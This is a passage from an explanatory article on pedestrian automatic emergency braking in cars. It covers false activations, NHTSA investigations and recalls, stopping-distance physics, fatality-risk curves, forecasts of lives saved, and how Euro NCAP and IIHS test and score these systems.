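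Harmless encounters with pedestrians are far more common than collisions, so that false activation rate could be intolerable to drivers even if it looks good in a simulation. If a car passed 20 people a day in situations like the simulated ones, it would brake needlessly about every four or five days, though most everyday encounters are probably easier to judge.

### The risk of being struck from behind

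The main danger of a false activation is that the car behind will hit the braking car. Suppose two cars are traveling at 45 mph, one second apart, and the front car brakes hard to a stop. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car would need about 10 more meters to stop without hitting the first. A brief activation is less dangerous because the front car may lose only part of its speed.

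NHTSA has investigated false braking in several models. In 2019 it looked into the Nissan Rogue after more than 840 drivers complained that the car braked with nothing ahead, according to Claims Journal (2019). The reports included 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan offered owners a free software update.

The table below gives figures from four later cases. The first three are investigations, described in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) and in its 2024 and 2025 notices of the same title. The fourth is a recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026).

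| Models | Date | Vehicles covered | Reports | Reports per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | February 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 16 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | December 2024 | 101,066 | 187 | 185 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | January 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 161 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | May 2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 89 |

The rates are not directly comparable between cars because the first row counts only complaints that owners sent to NHTSA, while the others include reports that the manufacturer had received. The vehicles had also been on the road for different lengths of time.

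The CR-V and Accord case had grown to 1,294 complaints when NHTSA moved it to a more detailed stage and added newer models. Across all its sources, the agency counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. In the Insight and Passport case, owners blamed the braking for three crashes.

In both cases Honda suggested that some customers did not fully understand the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true, because a system can work as intended and still brake when the driver sees no reason for it. In 2026, the jury in a class action over the Honda systems rejected the owners' contract claims but could not agree on a claim under California consumer law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

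Hyundai recalled cars that could brake too early. The company said its conservative tuning of the camera software could make cars brake sooner than drivers expected. Four of the 376 reports described crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. Hyundai knew of no deaths in the United States. It first discussed a service campaign with NHTSA, then decided on a recall after hearing the agency's view. New software changes when the car brakes and how close it gets to the vehicle ahead.

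Reports about heavy trucks have been more serious. NHTSA lists 347 reports about automatic braking in Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022, including 24 crashes and one incident involving a death. Those figures do not apply to cars, which differ in weight and braking.

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often false activations happen. Many drivers never report one, and some may report braking for a real hazard they had not noticed. Publicity also affects the counts. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes an investigation of Tesla cars in which complaints rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news coverage. The Honda and Hyundai figures also cover automatic braking in general, so they don't show how often the cars braked for a supposed pedestrian.

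The Tesla case, often grouped with these, concerned braking that NHTSA said was separate from AEB. Owners complained of "phantom braking" while using cruise control or Tesla's driver assistance features. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports for 695,000 cars but found no collisions, and it closed the investigation in June 2026. So frequent unexpected braking does not necessarily lead to crashes, at least when it is mild and the driver can cancel it.

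### How carmakers limit false activations

**Late braking.** Volvo says it designed its system to act "as late as possible" to avoid unnecessary intervention. Waiting gives the person time to stop and the driver time to react, and it makes the prediction more accurate. But it also leaves less distance to brake, which is a bigger problem at higher speeds, especially if the car waits until it is too late to steer around the person. Suppose a driver could avoid a pedestrian by moving one meter sideways, which takes about 0.63 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². If the car began full braking 0.63 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, it could slow almost to a stop from 20 mph, but from 45 mph it would only slow to about 34 mph before impact.

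The first pedestrian systems worked mainly at low speeds. Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010), in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection*, found that an early Volvo system could avoid collisions at up to 35 km/h (22 mph). At about that speed, the car in the table above can wait to brake until the person reaches its path. A newer manual, Polestar's *Ability to reduce speed with assistance during collision risks*, gives a limit of 45 km/h (28 mph) for pedestrians and 60 km/h (37 mph) for vehicles. Above those speeds, braking can only make the collision less severe.

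Carmakers can also limit pedestrian braking to a range of speeds. At very low speeds, such as when parking, a car often passes close to people and objects without danger. One Volvo system does not work below about 4 km/h (2 mph), according to *Driver support*, a copy of the manual on ManualsLib. NHTSA proposed requiring a warning and automatic braking at any speed above 10 km/h (6.2 mph), along with two tests for false activation. At high speeds, the car would have to brake for people well outside its path, and an unnecessary stop would be more dangerous. The US rule requires cars to respond to pedestrians at up to 45 mph and to vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

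In a Volvo system described in Cision's *Pedestrian and Cyclist Detection with full auto brake*, the radar detects an object and the camera then confirms whether it is a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Requiring both sensors to agree can greatly reduce false activations because they tend to make different mistakes. If each wrongly reported an obstacle in 1 image out of 100, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in only 1 out of 10,000. But the car also misses any pedestrian that either sensor misses. If each sensor independently missed 10% of pedestrians, the car would miss 19%.

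In its Tesla investigation, NHTSA found that some patterns in the complaints and field data matched the company's mid-2021 switch from using radar to relying on cameras alone. Many drivers reported the braking in sunny weather with shadows on the road, which could confuse a camera but not a radar. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Better software may therefore have fixed much of the problem without a second sensor, although complaints also tend to fall as cars age and publicity fades.

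The backup brake in the corridor simulation waited for several detections in a row before activating, which helped keep its false activation rate low. At ten detections per second, waiting for three takes up to 0.3 seconds, and a car at 45 mph travels 6 meters in that time.

### Driver override and switching off

Drivers can usually cancel automatic braking by steering or pressing the accelerator, although the details vary by model. According to the Volvo manual on ManualsLib, the driver's actions always have priority, so the car will not intervene while the driver is actively steering, braking or accelerating, even if a collision is imminent. In the Tesla complaints, which concerned cruise control rather than AEB, drivers typically pressed the accelerator to cancel unexpected braking.

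Override lets a driver cancel the braking after seeing that the pedestrian has stopped, or while steering around them, when sudden braking could make the car harder to control. It also lets the driver limit the harm from a false activation. But the software cannot determine why someone is pressing the accelerator, so a drunk driver who has not noticed the pedestrian, or a driver who presses the wrong pedal, may cancel needed braking. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring a hard press or a sharp turn of the wheel, but this also makes deliberate override harder.

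Many cars also let the driver turn the system off. The Miami Herald reported that during the Honda trial, some owners said the braking had led them to stop driving their cars, although they could have switched it off with a button. The Volvo manual suggests that drivers who get too many warnings choose a shorter warning distance, which makes the warnings later and less frequent but leaves the driver less time to brake before the car does.

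NHTSA's reports on the Hyundai recall and the Honda Insight and Passport do not include how many owners switched the system off. Frequent false activations would give owners a reason to do so, and pedestrians would then lose all of the system's protection. Crash studies usually count a car with the system switched off as equipped, because they classify cars by what the manufacturer installed. Their results therefore reflect the system's effect as people actually use it, and may understate its effect when it is on.

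## How much speed braking removes and how many deaths that was expected to prevent

The distance a car needs to stop is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The car keeps its original speed during the delay before braking and then slows. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake to a stop.

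After the software decides to brake, the command takes a moment to pass through the car's computers, and the brakes then need time to build up pressure. Haus's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, cites mechanical delays of about 0.2 seconds. In the thesis's model, the deceleration then takes another quarter of a second to reach its full value. Because the car is already slowing during this time, the build-up adds only about as much stopping distance as an eighth of a second without braking. The whole delay is therefore equivalent to roughly 0.3 seconds without braking.

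Automatic braking can react sooner than a driver, but it cannot increase the tires' grip on the road, which mainly determines the maximum deceleration. Haus uses 7.8 m/s² for a dry road, 3.9 for a wet one and 2.9 for ice. Good tires can often exceed 3.9 m/s² on wet asphalt, but worn tires may do worse because shallow tread clears less water.

### Impact speeds from 25, 35 and 45 mph

Suppose the software triggers braking one second before impact, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the car then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

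| Speed before braking | Distance to the person | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 11.1 m | 11.0 m | None (the car just stops) |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 15.6 m | 19.8 m | 18 mph (30 km/h) |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 20.0 m | 31.0 m | 30 mph (48 km/h) |

The impact speeds come from a related formula:

impact speed² = speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance left for braking

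At 45 mph, which is 20 meters per second, the car travels 6 meters during the delay and has 14 meters left to brake. The impact speed is the square root of 400 − (2 × 8 × 14), or 13.3 meters per second (about 30 mph).

Braking removes about 16 mph from the 35 mph car and 15 mph from the 45 mph car. The amounts are similar because both cars brake for a little under a second before they reach the person. To stop from 45 mph, the car would have to trigger the brakes 1.55 seconds before it would otherwise hit the person, when someone walking across the road is usually still outside its path.

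Small changes in the delay matter. With no delay, the 35 mph car would stop in time, and the 45 mph car would hit the person at 20 mph instead of 30. Grip matters even more. On a wet road where cars can slow at only 4 m/s², the three cars would hit the person at about 18, 28 and 38 mph.

### Risk of death by impact speed

The risk of death rises slowly at low impact speeds and then steeply. The British research laboratory TRL estimated it at 1% at 20 mph, 7% at 30 mph and 31% at 40 mph, according to TransportXtra's *Speed link to casualties probed* (2010). German crash data show a similar pattern, with the risk at 50 km/h (31 mph) more than twice that at 40 km/h (25 mph) and more than five times that at 30 km/h (19 mph).

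Haus derived a formula from American crashes that also takes age into account. For an adult hit by the front of a car, with speed in km/h and age in years, it is:

risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(8.119 − 0.0968 × impact speed − 0.0364 × age))

Applied to the three cars above, it gives these risks:

| Speed before braking | Age 40, no braking | Age 40, with braking | Age 70, no braking | Age 70, with braking |
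|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 35 mph | 22% | 2% | 46% | 6% |
| 45 mph | 58% | 12% | 80% | 28% |

The 45 mph car still hits the person, but braking cuts a 40-year-old's risk of death by about 80%. This is why forecasts of lives saved can be high even though the system cannot stop a fast car in time. The benefit shrinks quickly if braking starts late. If the software triggered braking half a second before impact instead of one second, the car would hit the person at 41 mph, and the 40-year-old's risk of death would be 43%. On the wet road, with braking triggered the full second before impact, the risk would be 32%.

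Many of the people who survive would still have severe injuries. The AAA Foundation estimated that a pedestrian hit at 16 mph has, on average, a 10% risk of severe injury. The risk rises to 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph, then to 75% at 39 mph and 90% at 46 mph. A later version of this work, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), gives 17.1 mph as the speed at which the risk reaches 10%. It defines a severe injury as 4 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).

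Haus fitted a separate formula for pickups, vans and SUVs, which replaces the three numbers above with 7.264, 0.0752 and 0.0527. Under this formula, a 70-year-old hit at 30 mph would have a 50% risk of death, compared with 28% if hit by a car. This fits IIHS's finding that tall, blunt front ends are more dangerous, but the difference between the two curves was not statistically significant. The sample was small, with 21 deaths listed for cars and 15 for the larger vehicles, and the vehicles dated from the 1990s.

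### Why older curves overstated the risk

Older estimates of the risk of death were much higher, mainly because investigators were more likely to record crashes that killed or badly injured someone. Suppose cars hit 100 people at 30 mph and 8 of them die. If the investigators record every death but only a quarter of the 92 survivors, their data will contain 8 deaths among 31 people, which makes the risk look like 26% instead of 8%.

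*Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, by Rosén, Stigson and Sander, found a large bias of this kind in every pre-2000 paper it reviewed. Researchers can correct for it by weighting the recorded survivors to account for the missing ones, which in this example means counting each recorded survivor four times. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) also used weights, because French police records leave out many mild injuries.

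A pedestrian's risk of dying at a given impact speed has probably fallen too. *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* applied the same method to crash data from different periods and found that the risk was generally higher in the 1970s. In all its pedestrian data, the risk rose 3.5 to 5.5 times between 30 and 40 mph.

Another problem is that investigators have to estimate the impact speed afterward, from evidence such as skid marks and damage. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, examined how errors in these estimates affect the risk curves. Random errors tend to flatten a curve because they place some slower crashes among the fast ones and some faster crashes among the slow ones.

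A forecast of the percentage of deaths prevented depends more on how steeply the risk of death falls between the impact speeds with and without automatic braking than on the risk curve's overall height. Researchers use the same curve for both speeds, so a curve that overstates the risk does not necessarily inflate the forecast.

### How simulations produced the 84% to 87% forecast

IIHS cites a 2011 estimate, made before there was much crash data from equipped cars, that systems able to detect pedestrians and cyclists could prevent or mitigate up to 3,279 fatal crashes and 37,000 injury crashes a year. These figures count all the crashes the systems might affect, so they are an upper limit rather than a prediction.

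To predict the effect, a simulation repeats the calculation above for many real crashes:

1. Estimate how fast the car was going before anyone braked.
2. Estimate how long the person was in the road and in view.
3. Calculate the impact speed if the car had had pedestrian AEB.
4. Convert the actual and simulated impact speeds into risks of death, add up each set of risks, and compare the totals.

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2019 paper by Haus and two colleagues, which the thesis reproduces. A Toyota research center funded much of the thesis. The researchers used federal investigations of pedestrian crashes from 1994 to 1998, which include reconstructed impact speeds and detailed medical records. They excluded children under 15 and crashes with missing information, which left 338 crashes. Severe crashes were too common in this sample, so they weighted it to match the national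 mix of injuries.

In about 46% of cases, investigators found no evidence that the driver had braked, so the model used the impact speed as the speed before braking. For the others, the researchers tried assuming either gentle braking from two seconds before impact or firmer braking from 0.4 seconds before. They estimated how long each pedestrian had been in view from the number of unobstructed lanes the person had crossed, assuming 3 meters per lane and a walking speed of 1.15 to 1.45 meters per second. Someone who had crossed one clear lane would have been in view for at least two seconds.

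The tested designs braked between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, with a delay of up to 0.3 seconds. The best design, which braked at 1.5 seconds with no delay, cut the risk of death by 84% to 87% and the risk of serious injury by 83% to 87%. The weakest, which braked at 0.5 seconds with a 0.3-second delay, cut the risk of death by about 36%.

The stopping formula explains most of this gap. On a dry road, a car that starts braking 1.5 seconds before the expected impact can stop from about 48 mph, but one that starts 0.5 seconds before can stop only from about 13 mph. Even the best design could not prevent every collision, because some people came into view too late and some roads were wet or icy.

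The 84% to 87% reduction applies only to deaths in crashes that pedestrian AEB could affect, mainly those in which the front of a car or light truck hits the person. Haus estimated that these crashes account for 68.8% of pedestrian deaths. The forecast implies that if every car and light truck had the best design, total pedestrian deaths would fall by 58% to 60%. With the weakest design, they would fall by about 25%.

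A second model by Haus also counted a collision as avoided if the car slowed enough for the person to walk clear. It used the best braking design and varied the sensors' range and field of view. The predicted reduction in deaths ranged from 75% with the narrowest view and shortest range to 89% with the widest view and longest range. Sensors with a narrow view missed many more people, but probably mostly in low-speed turning crashes, which are rarely fatal. Extending the range beyond 50 meters made almost no difference, because the car never braked earlier than 1.5 seconds before impact.

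An earlier simulation in Volvo's traffic simulator predicted only 24% fewer pedestrian deaths, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation models show that collision warning systems with full auto-brake* (2017). That is plausible for an early system, since Volvo's could avoid collisions only at speeds up to 22 mph.

### The assumptions that matter most

The model assumed that the system detected everyone who was in the road with nothing blocking the view, in any light or weather. The estimated reduction is almost proportional to the share of these people detected. If a real system missed half of them at random, the 84% to 87% reduction would fall to about 43%. If it worked perfectly in daylight and twilight but never in the dark, the reduction would be about 20%, because roughly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. Haus describes the results as the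 maximum potential of the modeled system. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025) contrast them with the roughly 20% fewer collisions they observed in Sweden.

The model also treated every pedestrian it detected as about to be hit. At 1.5 seconds before impact, someone walking across the road is usually more than a meter outside the car's path and may still stop. The best design could therefore brake for many people who were never in danger, but the forecast did not count false activations.

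The model's assumption about the delay was also optimistic. It assumed that the brakes would be ready before the 1.5-second mark if the pedestrian had been in view long enough, so the delay mattered only when a pedestrian came into view late.

Haus studied video from ordinary drivers' cars to check how often pedestrians are in view long enough. In about 91% of the events, the pedestrian was visible in the road for more than one second. In 73%, the pedestrian was visible for at least 1.5 seconds, which would have given the best design its full braking time. Almost all the events were near misses and only two were collisions, so the figures may not hold for fatal crashes.

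In the 1990s data, the median impact speed was about 19 mph for cars going straight and 8 mph for turning cars. The weighting adjusted the crashes to match national injury records, but not current traffic speeds. If fatal crashes now happen at higher speeds, the same system would prevent a smaller share of deaths.

Other assumptions tend to make the estimated benefit too low. The simulated pedestrians kept walking at a steady speed, but a real person might jump back. The model behind the 84% to 87% estimate also counted a collision as avoided only if the car stopped completely.

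The forecast also assumed that every car and light truck had the system. In a separate projection, Haus estimated that pedestrian AEB would not reach 95% of vehicles on the road until 2053, with some reduction in crashes by 2030. That projection was based on how quickly ordinary AEB was spreading in 2015, before the industry's voluntary commitment, so pedestrian AEB may reach 95% sooner.

### NHTSA's 2017 forecast

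*Estimation of Potential Safety Benefits for Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems* (Yanagisawa, Swanson and colleagues, 2017), a forecast produced for NHTSA, used measurements from more than 1,600 test runs in which testers drove three production models toward dummies at about 10 to 40 mph. The cars avoided a walking adult in 397 of 497 runs (80%), but a running adult in 90 of 265 (34%). They avoided a child walking in full view in 167 of 194 runs (86%), but a child emerging from behind an obstruction in 42 of 108 (39%).

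The researchers then matched crashes from 2011 and 2012 to these tests and simulated each one with the braking the cars had shown on the track. They assumed the system would do nothing in crashes that matched no test. For each of two common situations, they reported the result for the best of the three cars. It avoided 76.4% of matched crashes in which the car was going straight and the person was crossing, and 85.9% of those in which the person was standing in the road or walking along it. The combined figure was 77.6%.

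That percentage applied to less than a third of the fatal crashes in which a car or other light vehicle first hit a pedestrian:

| Crashes included | Fatal crashes per year |
|---|---|
| A light vehicle first hit a pedestrian | 3,337 |
| The vehicle was moving forward, its front hit the person, and the driver did not try to avoid them | 2,193 |
| The vehicle was going straight and the person was crossing, standing in the road or walking along it | 2,016 |
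| The crash matched a track test (implied by the results) | About 1,040 |
| Pedestrian AEB would have prevented the crash | 810 |

The 810 crashes are 24% of the 3,337 and about 18% of all fatal pedestrian crashes in those years. The forecast 18% is less than a third of the 58% to 60% implied by Haus, although the headline figures of 77.6% and 84% to 87% look similar.

The forecast by Yanagisawa and colleagues was cautious, partly because they had only daylight tests and so assumed no benefit on unlit roads at night. They also assumed no benefit when the driver had tried to avoid the pedestrian, because they did not know how the driver's actions would affect the system.

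Other choices made the estimate optimistic. The researchers treated lit roads at night like roads in daylight, and they did not model wet or icy roads. For crashes above 40 mph, they used the test results from 40 mph. They also had no travel speed for most crashes, so they estimated the effect from the minority with enough information.

Slowing the car without stopping it added to the predicted benefit. In the matched crashes, Yanagisawa and colleagues predicted 95.8% fewer injuries rated 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. That would spare 1,391 people a year from such injuries, or 21% of those who suffer them when hit by a light vehicle. Warnings made no difference to the forecast because they came less than a second before the automatic braking.

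Later references to the forecast can mislead if they omit its limits. In a petition, IIHS (2022) described the forecast as up to 77% of fatal crashes in two common scenarios, in daylight or other lighted conditions. IIHS also noted that about 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes in 2020 happened in the dark on unlit roads.

### NHTSA's estimate for its 2024 rule

NHTSA estimated that its 2024 rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 nonfatal injuries a year. Those figures cover braking for vehicles ahead as well as for pedestrians.

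The agency's comparison of different versions of the rule roughly indicates the pedestrian share. It measures benefits in "equivalent lives," which count each injury as a fraction of a death based on its cost. The ranges reflect discount rates of 7% and 3%, which reduce the value of benefits that come later in a car's life.

| What the rule would require | Equivalent lives saved per year |
|---|---|
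| Braking for vehicles ahead only | 314–388 |
| Also braking for pedestrians in daylight | 384–473 |
| Also braking for pedestrians in the dark (the final rule) | 517–638 |
| Also braking for pedestrians when the car is turning (not adopted) | 555–684 |

By subtraction, pedestrian AEB accounts for about 203 to 250 of the equivalent lives expected to be saved each year, or 39% of the total. About two-thirds of those savings depend on braking in the dark. Covering turning cars as well would have saved another 38 to 46 equivalent lives, but NHTSA expected this to require two more cameras per car, and the estimated net benefit was lower.

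Pedestrians probably account for more than 39% (about 142) of the 362 deaths. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles injured about 320 people for every person killed, compared with about 12 for pedestrian crashes. Prevented injuries therefore make up more of the benefit of braking for vehicles than of braking for pedestrians.

Even if all 362 people were pedestrians, they would equal only about 5% of the pedestrians who died in 2024. The share is small partly because NHTSA estimated only the effect of the rule. The agency expected automakers to keep adding AEB voluntarily without it, so the estimate leaves out much of the benefit of systems already on the market.

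## How safety ratings test pedestrian AEB

Rating programs test pedestrian AEB by driving a car toward a dummy on a closed track and measuring how much the car slows before reaching it. The main programs for European and American buyers are the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), IIHS's ratings, and the US New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP), which NHTSA runs. All three exist to inform buyers, so a car can score badly and still be legal to sell.

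### A test run, step by step

In a typical run under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a car approaches at 60 km/h (37 mph) while an adult dummy walks into the road from the near side, which is the right in countries that drive on the right.

1. Technicians fit new tires of the original type, load the car to 200 kg including the driver and instruments, and set any adjustable warning to its middle position. If the carmaker asks, they first drive up to 100 km on ordinary roads so that the sensors can calibrate themselves.
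2. They check the conditions. The pavement must be dry and grippy, with no rain and at least 1 km of visibility. Daytime tests need at least 2,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day. Nobody tests while driving toward or away from direct sun, and the background must contain nothing shaped like a person.
3. Robots steer the car and hold its speed. The car must stay within 5 cm of its planned line and between 60 and 61 km/h.
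4. A platform carries the dummy, which has jointed limbs, toward the car's path at 5 km/h (3 mph). The technicians time its movement so that a chosen point on the car's front will hit it if the car does not brake.
5. If the car brakes, the accelerator comes up once the speed has dropped by 5 km/h, because a pressed pedal could override the system. Nobody touches the brake pedal.
6. The run ends when the car stops, hits the dummy or no longer has the dummy in its path.

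Instruments record the positions and speeds of the car and the dummy at least 100 times a second. The impact speed is the car's speed when the outline of its front meets an imaginary box around the dummy.

IIHS uses a similar setup, which it describes in *Front crash prevention*. A motor moves the dummy's legs while the platform pulls it across the road. The leg movement makes the dummy's radar echo more like a walking person's.

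The planned point of impact strongly affects how difficult a run is. Euro NCAP expresses it as a percentage of the car's width, measured from the near side, so 50% is the middle of the front. On a car 1.8 meters wide, the walking dummy is in front of the car for about 0.3 seconds before impact at the 25% point, and for almost a second at the 75% point. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² has to start 1.04 seconds before impact to stop from 60 km/h. At that moment, the dummy is still about a meter outside the car's path if the planned impact is at the 25% point, but almost at the edge of the path if it is at the 75% point.

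Real pedestrians often stop at the curb, but the test dummy always keeps going, so these runs don't penalize a car for braking early. Euro NCAP checks for unnecessary braking separately. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in tests at 40 km/h or above, the carmaker must submit evidence that false activations are rare in real driving. Euro NCAP may then run tests in which the car should not brake.

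### The scenarios at Euro NCAP and IIHS

Euro NCAP's current protocol took effect in January 2026 and was last revised in July. IIHS's current version dates from January 2024, according to IIHS's *Passenger vehicle test protocols and technical information*. The speeds below are the car's unless the table gives them for the dummy.

| Scenario | Euro NCAP | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph); dummy walks from the near side at 5 km/h or runs from the far side at 8 km/h; day, and night with low beams | 12 and 25 mph; dummy walks; dark, with low and high beams |
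| Child from behind parked cars | 10–60 km/h; day, and night with low beams | 12 and 25 mph; daylight only |
| Adult in the lane, facing away | Braking at 10–60 km/h, warning at 50–80 km/h (31–50 mph); dummy walks; day, and night without streetlights | 25 and 37 mph; dummy stands still; dark, with low and high beams |
| Car turning toward a crossing adult | Left turns at 10–25 km/h (6–16 mph), right turns at 10 km/h; day | Not tested |
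| Runs | Five randomly chosen combinations per scenario, with day and night counted separately; normally one run each | Three runs at each speed |
| Scoring rule | Partial credit for a low impact speed, but turning cars must avoid contact | Average speed reduction, plus points for an early warning at 37 mph |

Neither program tests braking for a pedestrian above 37 mph, which is slower than traffic on many of the roads where pedestrians die.

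For the child scenario, Euro NCAP parks two dark cars beside the road, a small family car next to the child's path and a small SUV behind it. In the turning scenarios, the test car does not use its turn signal, so the software cannot use the signal to predict the turn. In the nighttime walking-along scenario, cars use high beams if automatic high beams are standard and low beams otherwise.

IIHS adjusts its night scores for cars with high-beam assist, which switches automatically between high and low beams. If a car relies only on radar, IIHS may run all the tests in daylight, because darkness does not affect radar.

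The programs also differ on how early a warning must come when an adult is walking or standing in the lane. Euro NCAP requires 1.7 seconds before impact, and IIHS requires 2.1 seconds. In some of its tests with vehicle targets, Euro NCAP has a robot brake 1.2 seconds after the warning, to imitate a driver's reaction. A driver who reacted that quickly to a pedestrian warning would have 0.5 seconds to brake under Euro NCAP's limit. A car traveling at 80 km/h (50 mph) and braking at 8 m/s² would still be closing on the pedestrian at about 37 mph at impact. Under IIHS's limit, the driver would have 0.9 seconds, enough to slow from 37 mph to about 13 mph with the same braking. A warning early enough for either test may therefore come too late for the driver to stop, although the driver might be able to steer around the person.

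### How Euro NCAP turns a run into points

The frontal collision protocol is worth 60 points, including 10 for pedestrian scenarios: 5 for crossing, 2.5 for walking along the road, and 2.5 for turning. These points count toward Crash Avoidance, one of four parts of the overall rating, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), a news item from the European Transport Safety Council.

To score any points, a car must turn on its braking and warning systems at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to disable them with one quick push of a button. The car must also respond to an adult crossing from the near side at speeds as low as 10 km/h, by day and at night.

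Euro NCAP divides each scenario into a grid of cells, such as a 40 km/h approach with impact at the 25% point. Each cell belongs either to the standard range, which covers the basic tests and carries most of the points, or to the extended range, which varies the speed or point of impact. In the crossing and walking-along braking tests, the impact speed determines a color for the cell. These are the bands at a test speed of 60 km/h:

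| Impact speed | Color | Credit in the standard range |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Green | 1.00 |
| Up to 10 km/h (6 mph) | Yellow | 0.75 |
| Over 10 and up to 20 km/h (12 mph) | Orange | 0.50 |
| Over 20 and up to 30 km/h (19 mph) | Brown | 0.25 |
| Over 30 km/h | Red | 0 |

The credit does not closely follow the number of lives a car would save. A car that slowed from 60 to 32 km/h (37 to 20 mph) before impact would get a red cell and no credit, even though, by Haus's formula, that braking would cut a 40-year-old's risk of death from about 30% to 3%.

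The carmaker predicts a color for each cell, and the laboratory checks a random sample of those not predicted to be red. The pedestrian scenarios contain up to 286 cells, counting both day and night. The laboratory normally checks 50 of them, three standard and two extended cells in each of ten scenarios. If a run turns out worse than predicted, the carmaker can pay for two more, and the car must match the prediction in both.

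Suppose a carmaker submits predictions for the child scenario at night, where the standard range is worth 1 point and the extended range 0.125. The grid has 18 cells, and this example assumes six are standard and twelve are extended.

In the standard cells, the carmaker predicts green at 10, 20, 30 and 40 km/h, yellow at 50, and brown at 60, where the car would hit the child at 25 km/h. The score is:

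(4 × 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.25) × 1 ÷ 6 = 0.83 points

In the extended range, every color except red earns full credit. If the carmaker predicts that nine of twelve cells will not be red, the result is 75%. Euro NCAP rounds results down to 50%, 75% or 100%, so this car earns 75% of the 0.125 points, or about 0.09.

Next, the laboratory tests three of the standard cells. If all three match the predictions, the car keeps its 0.83 points. If only two match, it keeps 67% of them, or 0.56. If only one matches, the car keeps 33%, or 0.27 points, provided the carmaker's predictions came from simulations that met Euro NCAP's requirements. If the predictions were unsupported, it scores nothing. Euro NCAP allows a margin of 2 km/h, so the car could hit the child at up to 32 km/h in the 60 km/h run and still match its prediction of brown.

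With these penalties, exaggerating results lowers a carmaker's score on average. Suppose a car stops in nine of twelve standard cells and should be rated red in the other three. An honest carmaker would get 75% of the points. If the carmaker instead claimed twelve green cells without simulations, and the laboratory picked three cells at random, the carmaker would get full points about 38% of the time but would average about 71%.

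### Variations in weather, lighting and movement

Euro NCAP sets aside 1 of the 10 pedestrian points for what it calls robustness, meaning performance when conditions differ from the standard test. The dummy may move 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, start closer to the point of impact, or approach at an angle. In another variation, a human driver takes over from the steering robot four seconds before impact and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the dummy.

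For each scenario, the laboratory randomly picks one such variation that the carmaker says the car can handle and uses it in the standard tests. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the run without the variation, so the car loses robustness credit but not necessarily standard points.

Rain, fog, dirt, low sun and unusual clothing or accessories also count toward robustness, but the laboratory doesn't test them. Carmakers supply evidence from real driving instead. Rain, fog, dirt and ice together count as one variation, worth about 0.11 of the 10 pedestrian points, so a car could earn almost a full pedestrian score without showing that its system works in bad weather.

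Night tests count for much more, carrying 3 of the 8 pedestrian points in the standard range. But a carmaker could lose all 3 and collect most of the daytime points, so the overall rating alone is weak evidence of night performance.

In Euro NCAP's extended range, a car that monitors its driver may brake less, or not at all, when the driver is attentive, but it must perform as predicted when the driver is distracted. This could reduce unnecessary braking if the monitoring is accurate. A car can also earn credit in this range by steering around the dummy within its lane.

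### How IIHS scores a car

IIHS awards points for the average speed reduction over three runs at each speed. If a car approaching at 25 mph stops in two runs and hits the dummy at 10 mph in the third, its speed reductions are 25, 25 and 15 mph. The average is about 22 mph, so one collision does not mean that the car fails. Averaging rewards a car that usually stops and reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky run. It can also hide inconsistency, because a car that slowed by 22 mph in every run would have about the same average but would hit the dummy each time.

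IIHS gives the two crossing scenarios more weight than the one with an adult in the lane, because crossing crashes are more common. The final rating is good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

IIHS has made its pedestrian test more demanding at night. It began daytime ratings in 2019 and added a separate night test in August 2022, according to FenderBender's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). In 2024 it replaced both with the current test, which normally runs all adult-dummy trials in the dark. Before the change, a car could win IIHS's lower award, Top Safety Pick, even if it could not detect pedestrians in the dark, according to Automotive Fleet. For 2026, IIHS requires an acceptable or good pedestrian rating for that award and a good rating for the higher one, Top Safety Pick+.

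Ratings from before and after 2024 are not directly comparable. A car with the top daytime rating in 2021 had not passed any IIHS test of pedestrian AEB in the dark.

### What changed in US NCAP

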